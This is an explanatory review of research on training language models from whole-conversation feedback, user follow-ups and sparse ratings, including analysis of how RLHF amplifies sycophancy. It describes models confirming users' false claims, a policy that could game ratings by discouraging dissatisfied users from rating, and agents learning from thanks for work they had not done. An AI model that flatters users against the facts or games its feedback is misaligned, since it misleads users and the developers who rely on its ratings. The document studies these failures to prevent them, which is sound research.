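The DPO model did worse than the untrained one from the second turn on, as expected under covariate shift. Letting the policy continue from its own history accounts for much of the improvement, and training every turn on the final result adds a little more. The 70B model was far better than Gao and colleagues' small model at the start of conversations, but the small model led by 4.2 points at turn four and 3.2 at turn five. Gao and colleagues emphasise this later lead, though with 500 conversations the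 standard error of such a difference is about 3 points.

### Simulating what a reply leads to

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, concentrate on a particular failure of per-response approval, which is that models answer vague requests without finding out what the user wants. Their *multiturn-aware reward* for a reply is the average, over simulated continuations of the conversation, of

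task success + engagement score − length penalty.

A language model plays the user, with a goal hidden from the model being trained. Task success measures how well the result meets that goal, an AI judge scores engagement, and a length penalty grows with the amount of text, up to a limit of 1. The simulation stops after a few further turns to save computation.

One of their examples closely resembles the shopper's conversation. A simulated user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The first reply supplies code, but the code converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. The second reply asks about the user's preferences first. A judge of helpfulness preferred the first reply. A check of the code gave both replies zero, since the first was wrong and the second contained no solution. The multiturn-aware reward was much higher for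 the second reply, and the conversation that followed it ended with code that passed every test.

Wu and colleagues also varied how many turns ahead the simulation looked. With no look-ahead, the reward still included task success, engagement and length, but only for the reply itself. Training on this reward gave worse results than training with one, two or three simulated turns, and two turns gave the best balance of quality and computation. Because the reward had the same components each time, this is good evidence that looking ahead itself matters.

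They trained Llama 3.1 8B in several ways. The table shows the version that used DPO on fresh conversations, with GPT-4o mini as the user:

| Task and measure | Untrained model | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target text (0–100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: share of programs that pass | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: share of correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
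| Interactivity: average over the three tasks (0–100) | 37.3 | 47.2 | 68.0 |

The headline 18.5% gain in task performance is relative to the model told to ask questions, and amounts to 1.8 to 4 points. The much larger gain in interactivity is less impressive, because an AI judge measured it and the training had rewarded something very similar.

The trained model also asked unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the untrained model, but it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

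#### A test with real users

In the final test, 201 people wrote a blog post, story or personal statement over at least eight turns with one of three assistants. CollabLLM's users were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than the untrained model's users. About 57% of them gave their document a score above about 9, which the researchers call "very good", compared with 39% of the untrained model's users. Ratings of the untrained model fell as conversations went on, and one participant complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". CollabLLM's users complained that it asked for information they had already given.

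This is stronger evidence than simulated wins because real people gave the ratings after a real task. However, the participants rated their own documents, and no independent reader rated them. More importantly, neither of the other two assistants had received further training on ratings of single replies, so the study shows that people liked the trained model better, but not that training on whole conversations was the reason. Role-playing simulators also did poorly in the 2026 comparison described earlier, which is a further reason for doubt.

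### Good answers, bad conversation

In *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025) looked directly for conflicts between judging each reply and judging the whole conversation. Their chatbot, based on Llama 2 7B, can give more weight to being helpful or to being harmless. It holds five-turn conversations with simulated users, either experts who want accurate information or children who want to avoid harmful content. The simulated user scores each reply, and at the end another model judges whether that user would be satisfied with the whole conversation.

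The researchers report that optimising single replies could make the whole conversation worse. Some replies that encouraged harm were acceptable on their own but damaged the conversation over five turns. The policy that did best over whole conversations used the final judgements to choose the right balance for each kind of user.

The difference between the judges may explain part of the conflict. A copy of Llama 2 7B scored the single replies for usefulness and quality, while the much larger Llama 3 70B judged satisfaction with the whole conversation. The larger model may have detected harm that the smaller one would have missed however much of the conversation it judged. The experiment shows that high scores for single replies can go with poor final judgements, but it doesn't isolate the effect of judging more of the conversation.

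Its training method is useful because it needs few of the scarce final labels. The method first uses frequent feedback on single replies to train a small family of policies that differ only in the weight they give to helpfulness and harmlessness. It then uses the final labels only to learn which policy suits which user. In a numerical example with 50 quantities to learn, 49 of which can be learned from the frequent feedback, Rastogi and colleagues calculate that this reduces the number of final labels needed by about 98%. The reduction depends on the frequent feedback being mostly right. If raters' approval of single replies is misleading throughout, every policy in the family will share the fault.

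Very few of the final judgements in these experiments came from people:

| Study | Who played the user | Final judgement in training | Final judgement in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shani and colleagues, tutoring | A small language model | A model trained on Gemini Ultra's choices | Gemini Ultra and a smaller AI judge |
| Shani and colleagues, car sales | A small language model | Sale price | Sale price |
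| Gao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | The reward model ArmoRM | GPT-4 |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, then 201 people | Task measures and an AI judge | Task measures, AI judges, then the 201 people |
| Rastogi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B |

### How much data does one final label cost?

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses a hard case to prove a lower limit on what learning from final labels requires. At each step, one action is slightly better than the other, and the learner sees only a final yes-or-no label whose average reflects the total quality of the actions.

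Suppose a conversation has ten replies and raters judge it only at the end. Each good reply scores 0.6, each poor one scores 0.4, and the chance of a thumbs-up is the average of the ten scores. A conversation with ten good replies then gets a thumbs-up 60% of the time, and one with nine good replies and one poor one gets it 58% of the time. For that difference to be twice its standard error, a developer would need about 4,800 conversations of each kind. If raters instead judged that one reply, giving a thumbs-up 60% of the time if it was good and 40% if it was poor, 48 ratings of each kind of reply would be enough.

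The final label therefore requires 100 times as many conversations, the square of the number of replies. Raters make only ten times as many judgements, 4,800 compared with the 480 needed to label every reply in 48 conversations. A hundred-step task would need 10,000 times as many runs and 100 times as many judgements.

#### When the cost stays manageable

These factors are large, but researchers had feared something much worse. The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with length, so it might seem that learning from final labels would require exponentially more data. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that it doesn't under certain conditions. They consider a fixed set of n recorded trajectories of H steps, each labelled with its total reward. A reward function for single steps is fitted so that its sums match the totals. For any policy,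 the error in the predicted total is then at most about

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n),

where N is the number of reward functions under consideration and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the policy is more likely than the recorded data to reach some state and take some action there. To keep the error constant, n has to grow in proportion to H³ × C, so doubling the length multiplies the guaranteed requirement by eight if coverage stays the same.

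A fitted reward can match the total even when it contains errors, because the errors can cancel. For example, it might give turn two a point too many and turn four a point too few. The proof addresses this by relying on many different beginnings leading to the same state and many different endings following it. If only some beginnings contain the error, the totals for some combinations will be wrong, and the error will show up in the data. If the errors cancel in every combination, they also cancel for the new policy and do no harm.

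Coverage makes this result hard to apply to language models. Suppose the recorded policy asked a clarifying question half the time at every turn, and the new policy always asks one. The new policy is twice as likely to ask at any single turn, but 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely to ask at all ten turns of a conversation, and about a million times as likely to ask at all twenty turns of a longer one. A language model's state usually includes the whole transcript, so the last state identifies the entire conversation, and C is 1,024 for ten turns. C would be 2 if conversations kept returning to the same few states.

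Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of DPO, saying that their bounds help most where states don't contain the whole history, as in robotics. The theory would be more useful for chat models if a short summary, such as the shopper's budget and what she believes about the discount, contained everything that mattered for the rest of the conversation.

If raters compare complete trajectories and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the bound also grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. When one conversation is far better than another, nearly everyone prefers it, so more comparisons provide little information about how much better it is.

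A policy that has to collect its own data faces a harder problem, because it may never find a good trajectory. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an algorithm that learns from final labels alone under suitable conditions, but also proves that for some problems feedback on every step is fundamentally better. Suppose a task succeeds only if the policy chooses correctly between two options at every step. A policy that guesses will succeed about once in 32 attempts at a five-step task and about once in a million at a twenty-step task. Until it succeeds, every final label is the same, whereas labels on each step would be informative from the first attempt.

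### Labels on every step in mathematics

The best-known experiments on this question come from mathematics. *Outcome supervision* labels only the final result, while *process supervision* labels each step of the reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark the steps of solutions written by a version of GPT-4 as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, which produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They used these labels to train a reward model that estimates the probability that each step is correct, and multiplied the probabilities to score a solution. For comparison, they trained a second reward model only on whether final answers were right.

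Each reward model then selected the solution it scored highest from many solutions to the same problem. The model trained on steps selected a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems, and it did better than the other model however many solutions there were to choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the other model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that step labels improved performance in this work about as much as an eightfold increase in training compute would have.

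The two large reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with smaller ones. They used their best reward model to label the same solutions either step by step or as a whole. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data. Because the researchers stopped labelling at the first mistake, both methods supplied the same information about a correct solution, and step labels added only the location of the first mistake in an incorrect one. Step labels did better because they solved part of the credit assignment problem for the learner.

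These results are consistent with the theory. A proof that the extra data needed isn't exponential still allows a factor of 100, which can be decisive when data are limited. The theory also assumes that the final label is the true total of the steps, but solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning still pass a final-answer check. This accounts for some of the difference, since the large reward model's labels on whole solutions worked noticeably better than answer checks, though not as well as labels on steps. A mathematical solution is also a transcript in which each state contains everything before it, so it lacks the favourable coverage that Jia and colleagues' proof requires.

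Lightman and colleagues tested only how well reward models select solutions, and did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote them. They note that in 2022 Uesato and colleagues, using a weaker model and less human feedback, found that process and outcome supervision led to similar final performance on grade-school mathematics.

#### Deriving step labels from final results

Later work reduces the need for people to label steps. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a model on final answers to estimate, partway through a solution, the chance that the solution will end correctly. A sharp fall in this estimate marks the likely location of the first error. The method gives a step a negative label if the relative fall after it passes a chosen threshold. For example, a drop from 80% to 30% is a relative fall of 62.5%.

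Jia and colleagues justify a related approach, which restarts a task from the middle many times and records how it ends. An action's *advantage* is the average result after taking it minus the average result from the state where it was taken. They prove that advantages can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best. Using the averages themselves as step rewards can lead to the wrong policy, partly because each average includes all the reward still to come. Adding them up therefore counts a reward at turn five once for every turn that leads to it.

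Such methods matter most for *agents*, models that carry out long tasks by running programs, searching the web or using other tools. Shani and colleagues' framework allows for tool use, but they tested it on dialogues, and the conversations in REFUEL's tests and the two-level study had at most five turns. Going from five steps to 100 would multiply the number of runs in the thumbs-up example by 400. Restarting from the middle is practical if the developer can restore the agent's surroundings exactly, as with a copy of a code repository, and automatic tests can then judge the many finished runs. Restarting is much harder once the agent has sent an email or a person has replied.

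## Can a model learn from occasional ratings and from what users do next?

A developer can't rerun a conversation once a person has replied, but the reply may show what the person thought of the response. If the shopper writes "no, the second discount comes off the reduced price", she gives the developer more information than a thumbs-down would, without being asked for a rating. Developers can avoid collecting a rating for every response by learning from such replies, or by asking raters about only a small number of well-chosen responses.

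### Choosing which comparisons to label

A reward model learns almost nothing from some comparisons. If both responses tell the shopper that she will pay $320, in slightly different words, the rater's choice may be close to random. If one says $300 and the other $320, the choice shows whether raters prefer the correct price or the lower one. A reward model's prediction can't always distinguish these cases in advance, because a prediction of 50% may mean either that raters are evenly split or that the model lacks the information to predict their choice.

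*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), attached 100 small extra networks to the reward model. Each network starts from different random values and learns from the same choices. Their predictions should agree where the data settle the answer and differ elsewhere.

Suppose there are four such networks. For the two wordings of the $320 answer, all four predict a 50% chance that the rater picks the first response, so the variance of their predictions is 0. For $300 against $320, they predict 90%, 80%, 20% and 10%. The average is again 50%, but the variance is 0.125, so this is the pair to show the rater.

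For each prompt, the policy generates 16 responses, and the algorithm sends the rater the pair with the highest variance. In one of the researchers' examples, the task was to classify a comment as positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

After every 64 prompts, the algorithm updates both the reward model and the policy, so the next comparisons come from a better policy. Ordinary RLHF, in this study, takes all its comparisons from the starting model. Earlier methods that updated continuously tended to improve and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by changing the signal that reinforces a response to

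predicted chance that it beats the other response − 1/2 + ε,

where ε is a small positive constant. With ε at 0.01, a response with a 70% chance of winning gets 0.21, and its rival gets −0.19.

The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it did as well against the starting model as ordinary RLHF did with 200,000. Some of this tenfold reduction comes from the continuous updates, which beat ordinary RLHF even when the algorithm picked pairs at random. The researchers also project that a million choices would match a billion under ordinary RLHF, but this projection extends two fitted curves far beyond the 200,000 training prompts.

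A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, made all the choices in place of human raters and also judged the final comparisons. The experiment is good evidence that the algorithm can learn one rater's preferences from far fewer labels, but weaker evidence that it can do the same with a crowd of people who disagree with each other and get tired. The algorithm chooses only which two responses to compare. Every prompt it uses still gets a label, and the researchers leave the choice of prompts to future work.

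### What does an unrated response tell the learner?

Users of a product decide whether to rate its responses, and most responses go unrated. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of problem with *monitored Markov decision processes*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent sees the reward for each action. A monitored one adds a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees the reward. When the reward is hidden, the agent receives a marker that means "unobservable", but the reward still counts towards the agent's performance.

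An unobservable reward is different from a reward of zero. Suppose users rate 10 of 100 replies, eight with a thumbs-up (+1) and two with a thumbs-down (−1). The ratings average 0.6, but a developer who counts silence as zero gets 0.06. Under that rule, a poor reply scores better if nobody rates it than if it gets a thumbs-down, so a policy could raise its score by discouraging dissatisfied users from rating.

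Agents often explore by assuming that anything untried is good until experience shows otherwise. This also fails when rewards are hidden. *Beyond Optimism* gives the example of an agent that can fetch a small coin or a more distant large one, with a penalty for each step. It observes a coin's value only if it has first pressed a button. An optimistic agent that never presses the button keeps valuing both coins equally, so it always takes the nearer one. To correct this, it has to make a detour to the button, which would be a waste of time if it already had the right values. Pressing the button is like interrupting a chat user to ask for a rating, which is worth the annoyance when her answer could change what the policy does.

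Some of these problems have no solution. According to *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025), a problem is solvable if at least one policy is best under every reward function that the agent can't tell apart from the true one. If the agent never sees any rewards, the case is hopeless. Suppose users rate flattering advice when they are pleased with it, and nobody harmed by it returns to say so. The ratings would then be the same whether flattery is harmless or harmful, and the developer couldn't find out which by collecting more data of the same kind.

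*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of an agent that observes its rewards only in places with measuring instruments. Similarly, conversations about code often reveal whether a response worked, because users run the code and report errors, but conversations about careers mostly don't.

### Rereading a response with the follow-up in view

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that models can often correct themselves after a user complains. Its method, a form of *self-distillation*, trains the model to respond from the start as it would have if it had known what the user would say next.

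In their example, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model replies "YES, water is wet." and the user objects: "I said YES or NO only." The method adds the objection to the original prompt, labelled as a future message. The same model then goes through its old reply token by token, without writing a new one, and works out how likely each token is now. The training signal for a token is

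ln(probability with the follow-up in view / probability without it).

Suppose "YES" had a probability of 60% originally and has 70% with the objection in context. Its signal is ln(0.7/0.6), or about +0.15, so training makes it slightly more likely. The comma after it had a probability of 50% but has only 2% with the objection in context, because the model would then stop after "YES". Its signal is ln(0.02/0.5), or about −3.2, so training makes it much less likely. The method therefore solves a small credit assignment problem, since a thumbs-down would also have counted against the correct "YES". It needs no reward model or rater, and it uses a real message, whereas hindsight simulation relies on a made-up continuation.

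If the next message has nothing to do with the reply, the probabilities should hardly change. When a user who had asked for an email followed up with "What is 27\*4?", the signal was close to zero for every token.

The researchers trained four small models on about 14,000 real conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The models were therefore learning from reactions to other models' replies. One set of conversations came from a filtered collection that keeps roughly the 3% of a larger archive that contains signs of feedback, and a second set came from the archive at random. The table shows the scores of Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba:

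| Test | Before training | Filtered conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (an AI judge's preference) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

These gains are small, but they require no labels. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding. With random conversations, Qwen3-8B barely improves, so the method depends on users who say what was wrong.

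The method worked much faster on personal style. The researchers simulated a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly answers. An AI judge preferred the trained model to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. When the researchers reversed the user's tastes after 250 interactions, the model's style soon reversed too.

### Adding a vote to the hint

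Many follow-ups show whether the user was satisfied without showing what to change. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes up to two signals from each one. An AI judge scores the response +1, −1 or 0 based on whatever came next. If the follow-up contains a usable correction, the judge condenses it into a hint of one to three sentences. The method then compares the model's token probabilities with and without the hint, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues do with the raw message. The training objective adds the two signals together.

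Bad hints can destabilize training by making the model's own wording look extremely improbable. The researchers therefore generate several hints and use the one that changes the model's most likely tokens least. They also cap the signal from any single token.

They tested the method on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with simulated users who were handling school mathematics. A student wanted answers that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed marking, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. None of them mentioned these preferences in the first message. The researchers counted how many sessions it took before the model's first reply suited the user three times in a row:

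| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Notes in memory, no training (two systems) | 14.5 and 14.9 | 15.1 and 15.1 |

Combining the signals clearly helped. But for a single user, training was no faster than letting the assistant keep notes, which leaves the model unchanged. The preferences were also easy to satisfy superficially. Marking counted as detailed if it ran to at least 100 tokens, and comments counted as friendly if they contained phrases such as "well done!"

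After an agent acts, the next thing it receives may be a tool's output or an error report instead of a message from a person. When Wang and colleagues added the judge's votes on individual steps to the reward for the final result, a tool-using model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 0.19 to 0.25.

### A model that trains on its own work every night

Both methods have to interpret politeness. *OpenClaw-RL* instructs its judge to count it as success when a user says thanks or moves on. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when a model is trained on such interpretations night after night.

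The learner was Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, a model small enough to run on a phone. Each day it attempted 30 purchases in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. At night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The judge varied between runs. Every morning, the model took a test of 50 other purchases, scored from 0 to 100.

When the judge had access to the true outcome, the score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, the score rose to 55 after a week but fell to 27 after two. Letting it read the user's words as well didn't prevent the decline. In five such runs that lasted a simulated year, the average score peaked at 52 around day 6 and finished at 5.

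Kongsilp then gave the job to a separate small model that read only the user's request and reaction, and whose own training had finished beforehand. The learner couldn't influence how it read people. He built three versions, which treated ambiguous reactions differently:

| Reaction | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | No lesson | No lesson | No lesson |
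| The next request, without comment | Sometimes approval | Mostly no lesson | No lesson |
| "I guess that'll do" | Full approval | No lesson | No lesson |
| "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" | Full approval | Often approval | No lesson |

The first version worked adequately with users who reacted plainly to the result. Four of its five runs scored between 34 and 59 after two weeks, although no run had learned from more than seven attempts. The second version faced more realistic users, some of whom gave up politely. Three of its five runs collapsed on the first day and never recovered. In one case, the model bought nothing, but the user thanked it warmly before leaving, and the model learned from that attempt.

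The third version first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, then whether the verdict is good. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. It also recognized fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the runs with the true outcome. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failed attempts. They were learning from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the model with the true outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this scarcity caused the decline.

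Sarcasm should also count as unclear under the third version's rules, but the larger model that labelled the training reactions mistook about half of the sarcastic remarks for approval, even though it had written them itself. Kongsilp didn't include sarcasm among his simulated shoppers' behaviours, so the runs don't show how much damage it would do.

He also tried the third version on τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where the customer can't see whether the agent has really changed the booking. Customers sincerely thanked the agent for work it had not done, and the third version read their thanks correctly, so 80% of the lessons were failures. Over 30 days, a 1.7-billion-parameter model went from completing 23% of the test tasks to 4%. When he used the true outcomes instead of the customers' reactions, it still fell to 13%, perhaps because about three quarters of its lessons concerned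 airline bookings and it got worse at other tasks.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, most conditions had only three to five runs, and the model learned little in the shop except to complete a purchase instead of browsing until time ran out. A larger model may judge its own work more accurately and collapse less easily. The customer-service result will probably hold more widely, because no method of interpreting a user's reaction can supply information the user never had.

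### What if the user's correction is wrong?

Suppose the model tells the shopper that she will pay $320, and she replies, "No, two lots of 20% make 40%, so it's $300." If her message lowers the model's probability for "320" from 90% to 45%, the self-distillation signal for that token is ln(0.5), or about −0.69. Training then makes the right answer less likely the next time somebody asks, even if nobody objects. If her message barely changes the probability, the signal is close to zero and training does little harm. The harm therefore depends on how readily the model already gives in to mistaken objections.

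Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealized assumptions, their signal measures how well a response satisfies the user, apart from a correction term. So the signal favours $300 if that is the answer she would rather hear, and nothing in the mathematics prevents this.

The researchers didn't measure this effect. After training, Qwen3-8B scored the same as before on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but that test doesn't include users who argue with the model. In the experiments on personal style, the AI judge had instructions to ignore factual correctness. One simulated user disliked "sycophancy", but this meant opening phrases such as "Good question." The researchers acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish benign signals from hostile ones. They suggest that the prompt containing the follow-up could also include principles for interpreting feedback, but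 they didn't test this.

Wang and colleagues name misleading corrections as an unsolved problem but didn't measure their effect. They instructed their judge to treat every request for a change as a sign of failure and didn't tell it to check whether the user was right. Their simulated users asked for changes of style, which users can hardly be wrong about.

Kongsilp measured the harm from mistaken thanks, but not from mistaken complaints. In his shop, a complaint makes the model try again with the user's words as a hint. If the user seems satisfied with the second attempt, the model trains on it and also learns to prefer it to the first. An unjustified complaint could therefore replace a good purchase with a worse one. This rarely happened in the experiments, because the simulated users knew how good each purchase was and never complained about one that was exactly right. The question doesn't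 arise in Asghari and colleagues' study, which has no follow-ups.

So none of these results rules out that the model becomes more compliant as it learns. A direct test would train a model on follow-ups from simulated users who dispute both right and wrong answers, then check whether its first answers to similar questions had become less accurate.

### Why fewer ratings can make each error count for more

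A rater who supplies 1,000 labels accounts for 0.5% of a set of 200,000 but 5% of a set of 20,000. Her careless choices and fixed habits, such as a liking for cheerful confirmations, have ten times the weight in the smaller set. Collecting several labels on the same question also reduces the effect of chance errors. If each label is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of five is wrong only about 6% of the time.

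Choosing comparisons by uncertainty may add to the problem. The algorithm selects pairs on which its networks disagree, so it has little earlier evidence to offset a wrong answer. We can't tell how serious this is from Asghari and colleagues' results, because the same simulated rater provided the training feedback and judged the final comparisons. If that rater had a bias, the policy would learn it, and the bias would count as an improvement in those comparisons.

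Kongsilp's runs are an extreme example of the danger. Models that learned from users' reactions had at most six lessons on the first night, so one bad lesson could be most of what they learned. Seven of the 20 runs with these models included a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended with a score of 3 or less. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything. There were few new lessons to replace the bad ones, so one model kept rehearsing them for 60 days.

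Learning from follow-ups concentrates influence in another way, because only some users write them. If about 3% of conversations contain useful feedback, the users who write complaints determine what the model learns for everyone.

If training needs fewer labels, the same budget can buy better ones. At the same price per judgement, the money for 200,000 comparisons would pay for ten raters to judge each of 20,000 comparisons, though pooling their answers wouldn't remove a bias that all ten share.

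## How can a reward separate agreeing with the user from being right?

If 55% of raters prefer the reply that confirms the shopper's $300 to the one that corrects it to $320, training on their choices will make the model agree with her more often. Developers can try to prevent this by correcting the reward, splitting it into parts, or changing what they ask raters to do. All of these methods require a way to tell when the shopper is wrong.

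### When training makes a model more agreeable

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia, works out when training has this effect. The analysis covers prompts in which the user states or implies something false. Let A be 1 for a response that agrees with the user and 0 for one that doesn't, let r be the reward, and let β be the weight of the KL penalty (the inverse of the paper's own β). The first theorem is then

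change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's responses. The covariance, over the same responses, is positive if agreeing responses have a higher average exp(r/β) than the others. Agreement therefore increases exactly when it is overrepresented among the responses with high rewards. The formula can also take the form

change = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

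where p is the starting rate of agreement, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average among corrections.

Suppose the shopper can get only two responses, which start out equally likely. The confirmation gets a reward of 1.0, the correction gets 0.8, and β is 0.5. Then m₁ is exp(2), or about 7.39, m₀ is exp(1.6), or about 4.95, and Z is 6.17. The change is 0.25 × 2.44 / 6.17, or about 0.10, so the model now confirms her mistake about 60% of the time.

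The factor p × (1 − p) is small if the starting model almost always gives the same answer. If it had confirmed the mistake only 1% of the time, the same training would have raised that rate to 1.5%. The researchers say that such consistency effectively eliminates the amplification, but whether it does depends on β. With β at 0.02, the rate would rise from 1% to more than 99%.

By the second theorem, when β is large enough that training changes the model only a little, agreement increases if agreeing responses earn more on average than corrections. With a smaller β, rare responses with very high rewards can reverse the result. Suppose every agreeing response earns 1, while a correction earns 3 one time in ten and otherwise 0, for an average of 0.3. If agreement starts at 50%, it rises to 55% with β at 2 but falls to 15% with β at 0.5, because the smaller β makes training strongly favour the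 few high-reward corrections.

A third theorem covers *best-of-N* selection, in which the model is unchanged and the reward model picks the highest-scoring of N responses. The change is then N × Cov(A, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the given one. Only the ranking matters, so if every agreeing response outscores every correction, even by a tiny amount, the user gets a correction only when all N responses are corrections. If the starting model agrees half the time and N is 4, she gets agreement 94% of the time.

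#### How raters' choices produce the reward gap

The gap in rewards has to come from comparisons between an agreeing response and a correction. For each such pair, let P be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing response. The researchers define the raters' bias on a prompt as

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)).

If 55% of raters prefer the confirmation, B is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, which is the gap between 1.0 and 0.8 in the shopper's case. By the fourth theorem, if raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model has learned them perfectly, agreement gets a higher reward on average exactly when B is positive.

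B can be negative even when raters prefer the agreeing response in most comparisons. Suppose that in nine of ten pairs they prefer it 60% of the time, but in the tenth it is so outrageous that they prefer it only 1% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet B is about −0.09, because under the formula a 1% win rate corresponds to a very large difference in scores.

Real choices rarely follow the formula exactly. The fifth theorem allows for this by subtracting a margin of error:

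average reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ × (1 − δ)),

where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting P, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With B at 0.2 and δ at 0.1, an average error of 1 percentage point still guarantees a gap of at least 0.09. With an error of 2 points, the theorem no longer guarantees any gap.

#### How often do reward models favour agreement?

The researchers used questions from SycophancyEval, a public test in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first one. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. For each prompt, the researchers instructed a model to write 64 responses that supported the user and 64 that were accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the responses.

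Agreement received a higher average reward than correction on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, and correction received more on the rest. Results were similar across the three reward models. This fits with the small average preference for unwarranted agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in human comparisons, since an average can be small even when many prompts show a clear bias in one direction or the other.

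The 30 to 40% figure is a rough estimate. The two sets of instructions may also have produced differences in tone and length, which the researchers didn't control for. Some prompts don't have a right answer, such as one where the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts the effect of selecting responses by reward. They sampled N responses from a different model and used the same reward model to pick the best one. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had earned more reward and fell on the others. That model also became more sycophantic after training with PPO. The best-of-N result confirms the direction of the effect, but it was expected, because a reward model tends to pick the kinds of responses it usually scores higher.

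### A penalty for agreeing with a mistake

The researchers next ask for the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. Among all policies that agree with false claims no more often than the starting model, they look for the one closest, in KL divergence, to the result of ordinary RLHF. The sixth theorem shows that there is exactly one. A developer can obtain it by subtracting a penalty λ (lambda) from the reward of every response that agrees with a false claim:

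corrected reward = r − λ × A, with λ = β × ln(m₁/m₀), or 0 if that is negative.

In the shopper's case, λ is 0.5 × (2.0 − 1.6) = 0.2. The confirmation now gets a reward of 0.8, the same as the correction, and both stay at 50%. All agreeing responses lose the same amount, so raters' preferences between two corrections, such as a friendly and a curt one, still affect the reward as much as before.

This only prevents the problem from getting worse. A starting model that confirms half of all mistakes will still do so after training. A developer who wanted fewer confirmations would need a larger penalty.

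Calculating λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the researchers also derive a single penalty for all false claims, which keeps agreement from rising on average. This penalty will be too small for some prompts and too large for others. For example, if the confirmation had received a reward of 1.4 instead of 1.0, a penalty of 0.2 would still have let the confirmation rise to 69%.

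#### What happens when the user is right?

The penalty must apply only to false claims, because penalizing all agreement would also discourage correct answers. Suppose a second shopper correctly says that the price is $320. If confirming the price again earns 1.0, disputing it earns 0.8, and both replies start at 50%, ordinary training raises the correct confirmation to 60%. A flat penalty of 0.2 on all agreement returns it to 50%, and a penalty of 0.4 lowers it to 40%.

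Whether a flat penalty helps therefore depends on how often users are right. If 80% of users are right, ordinary training gives the right answer 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% of the time in this example. The flat penalty of 0.2 lowers that to 50%. The penalty improves accuracy only if more than half of users are wrong.

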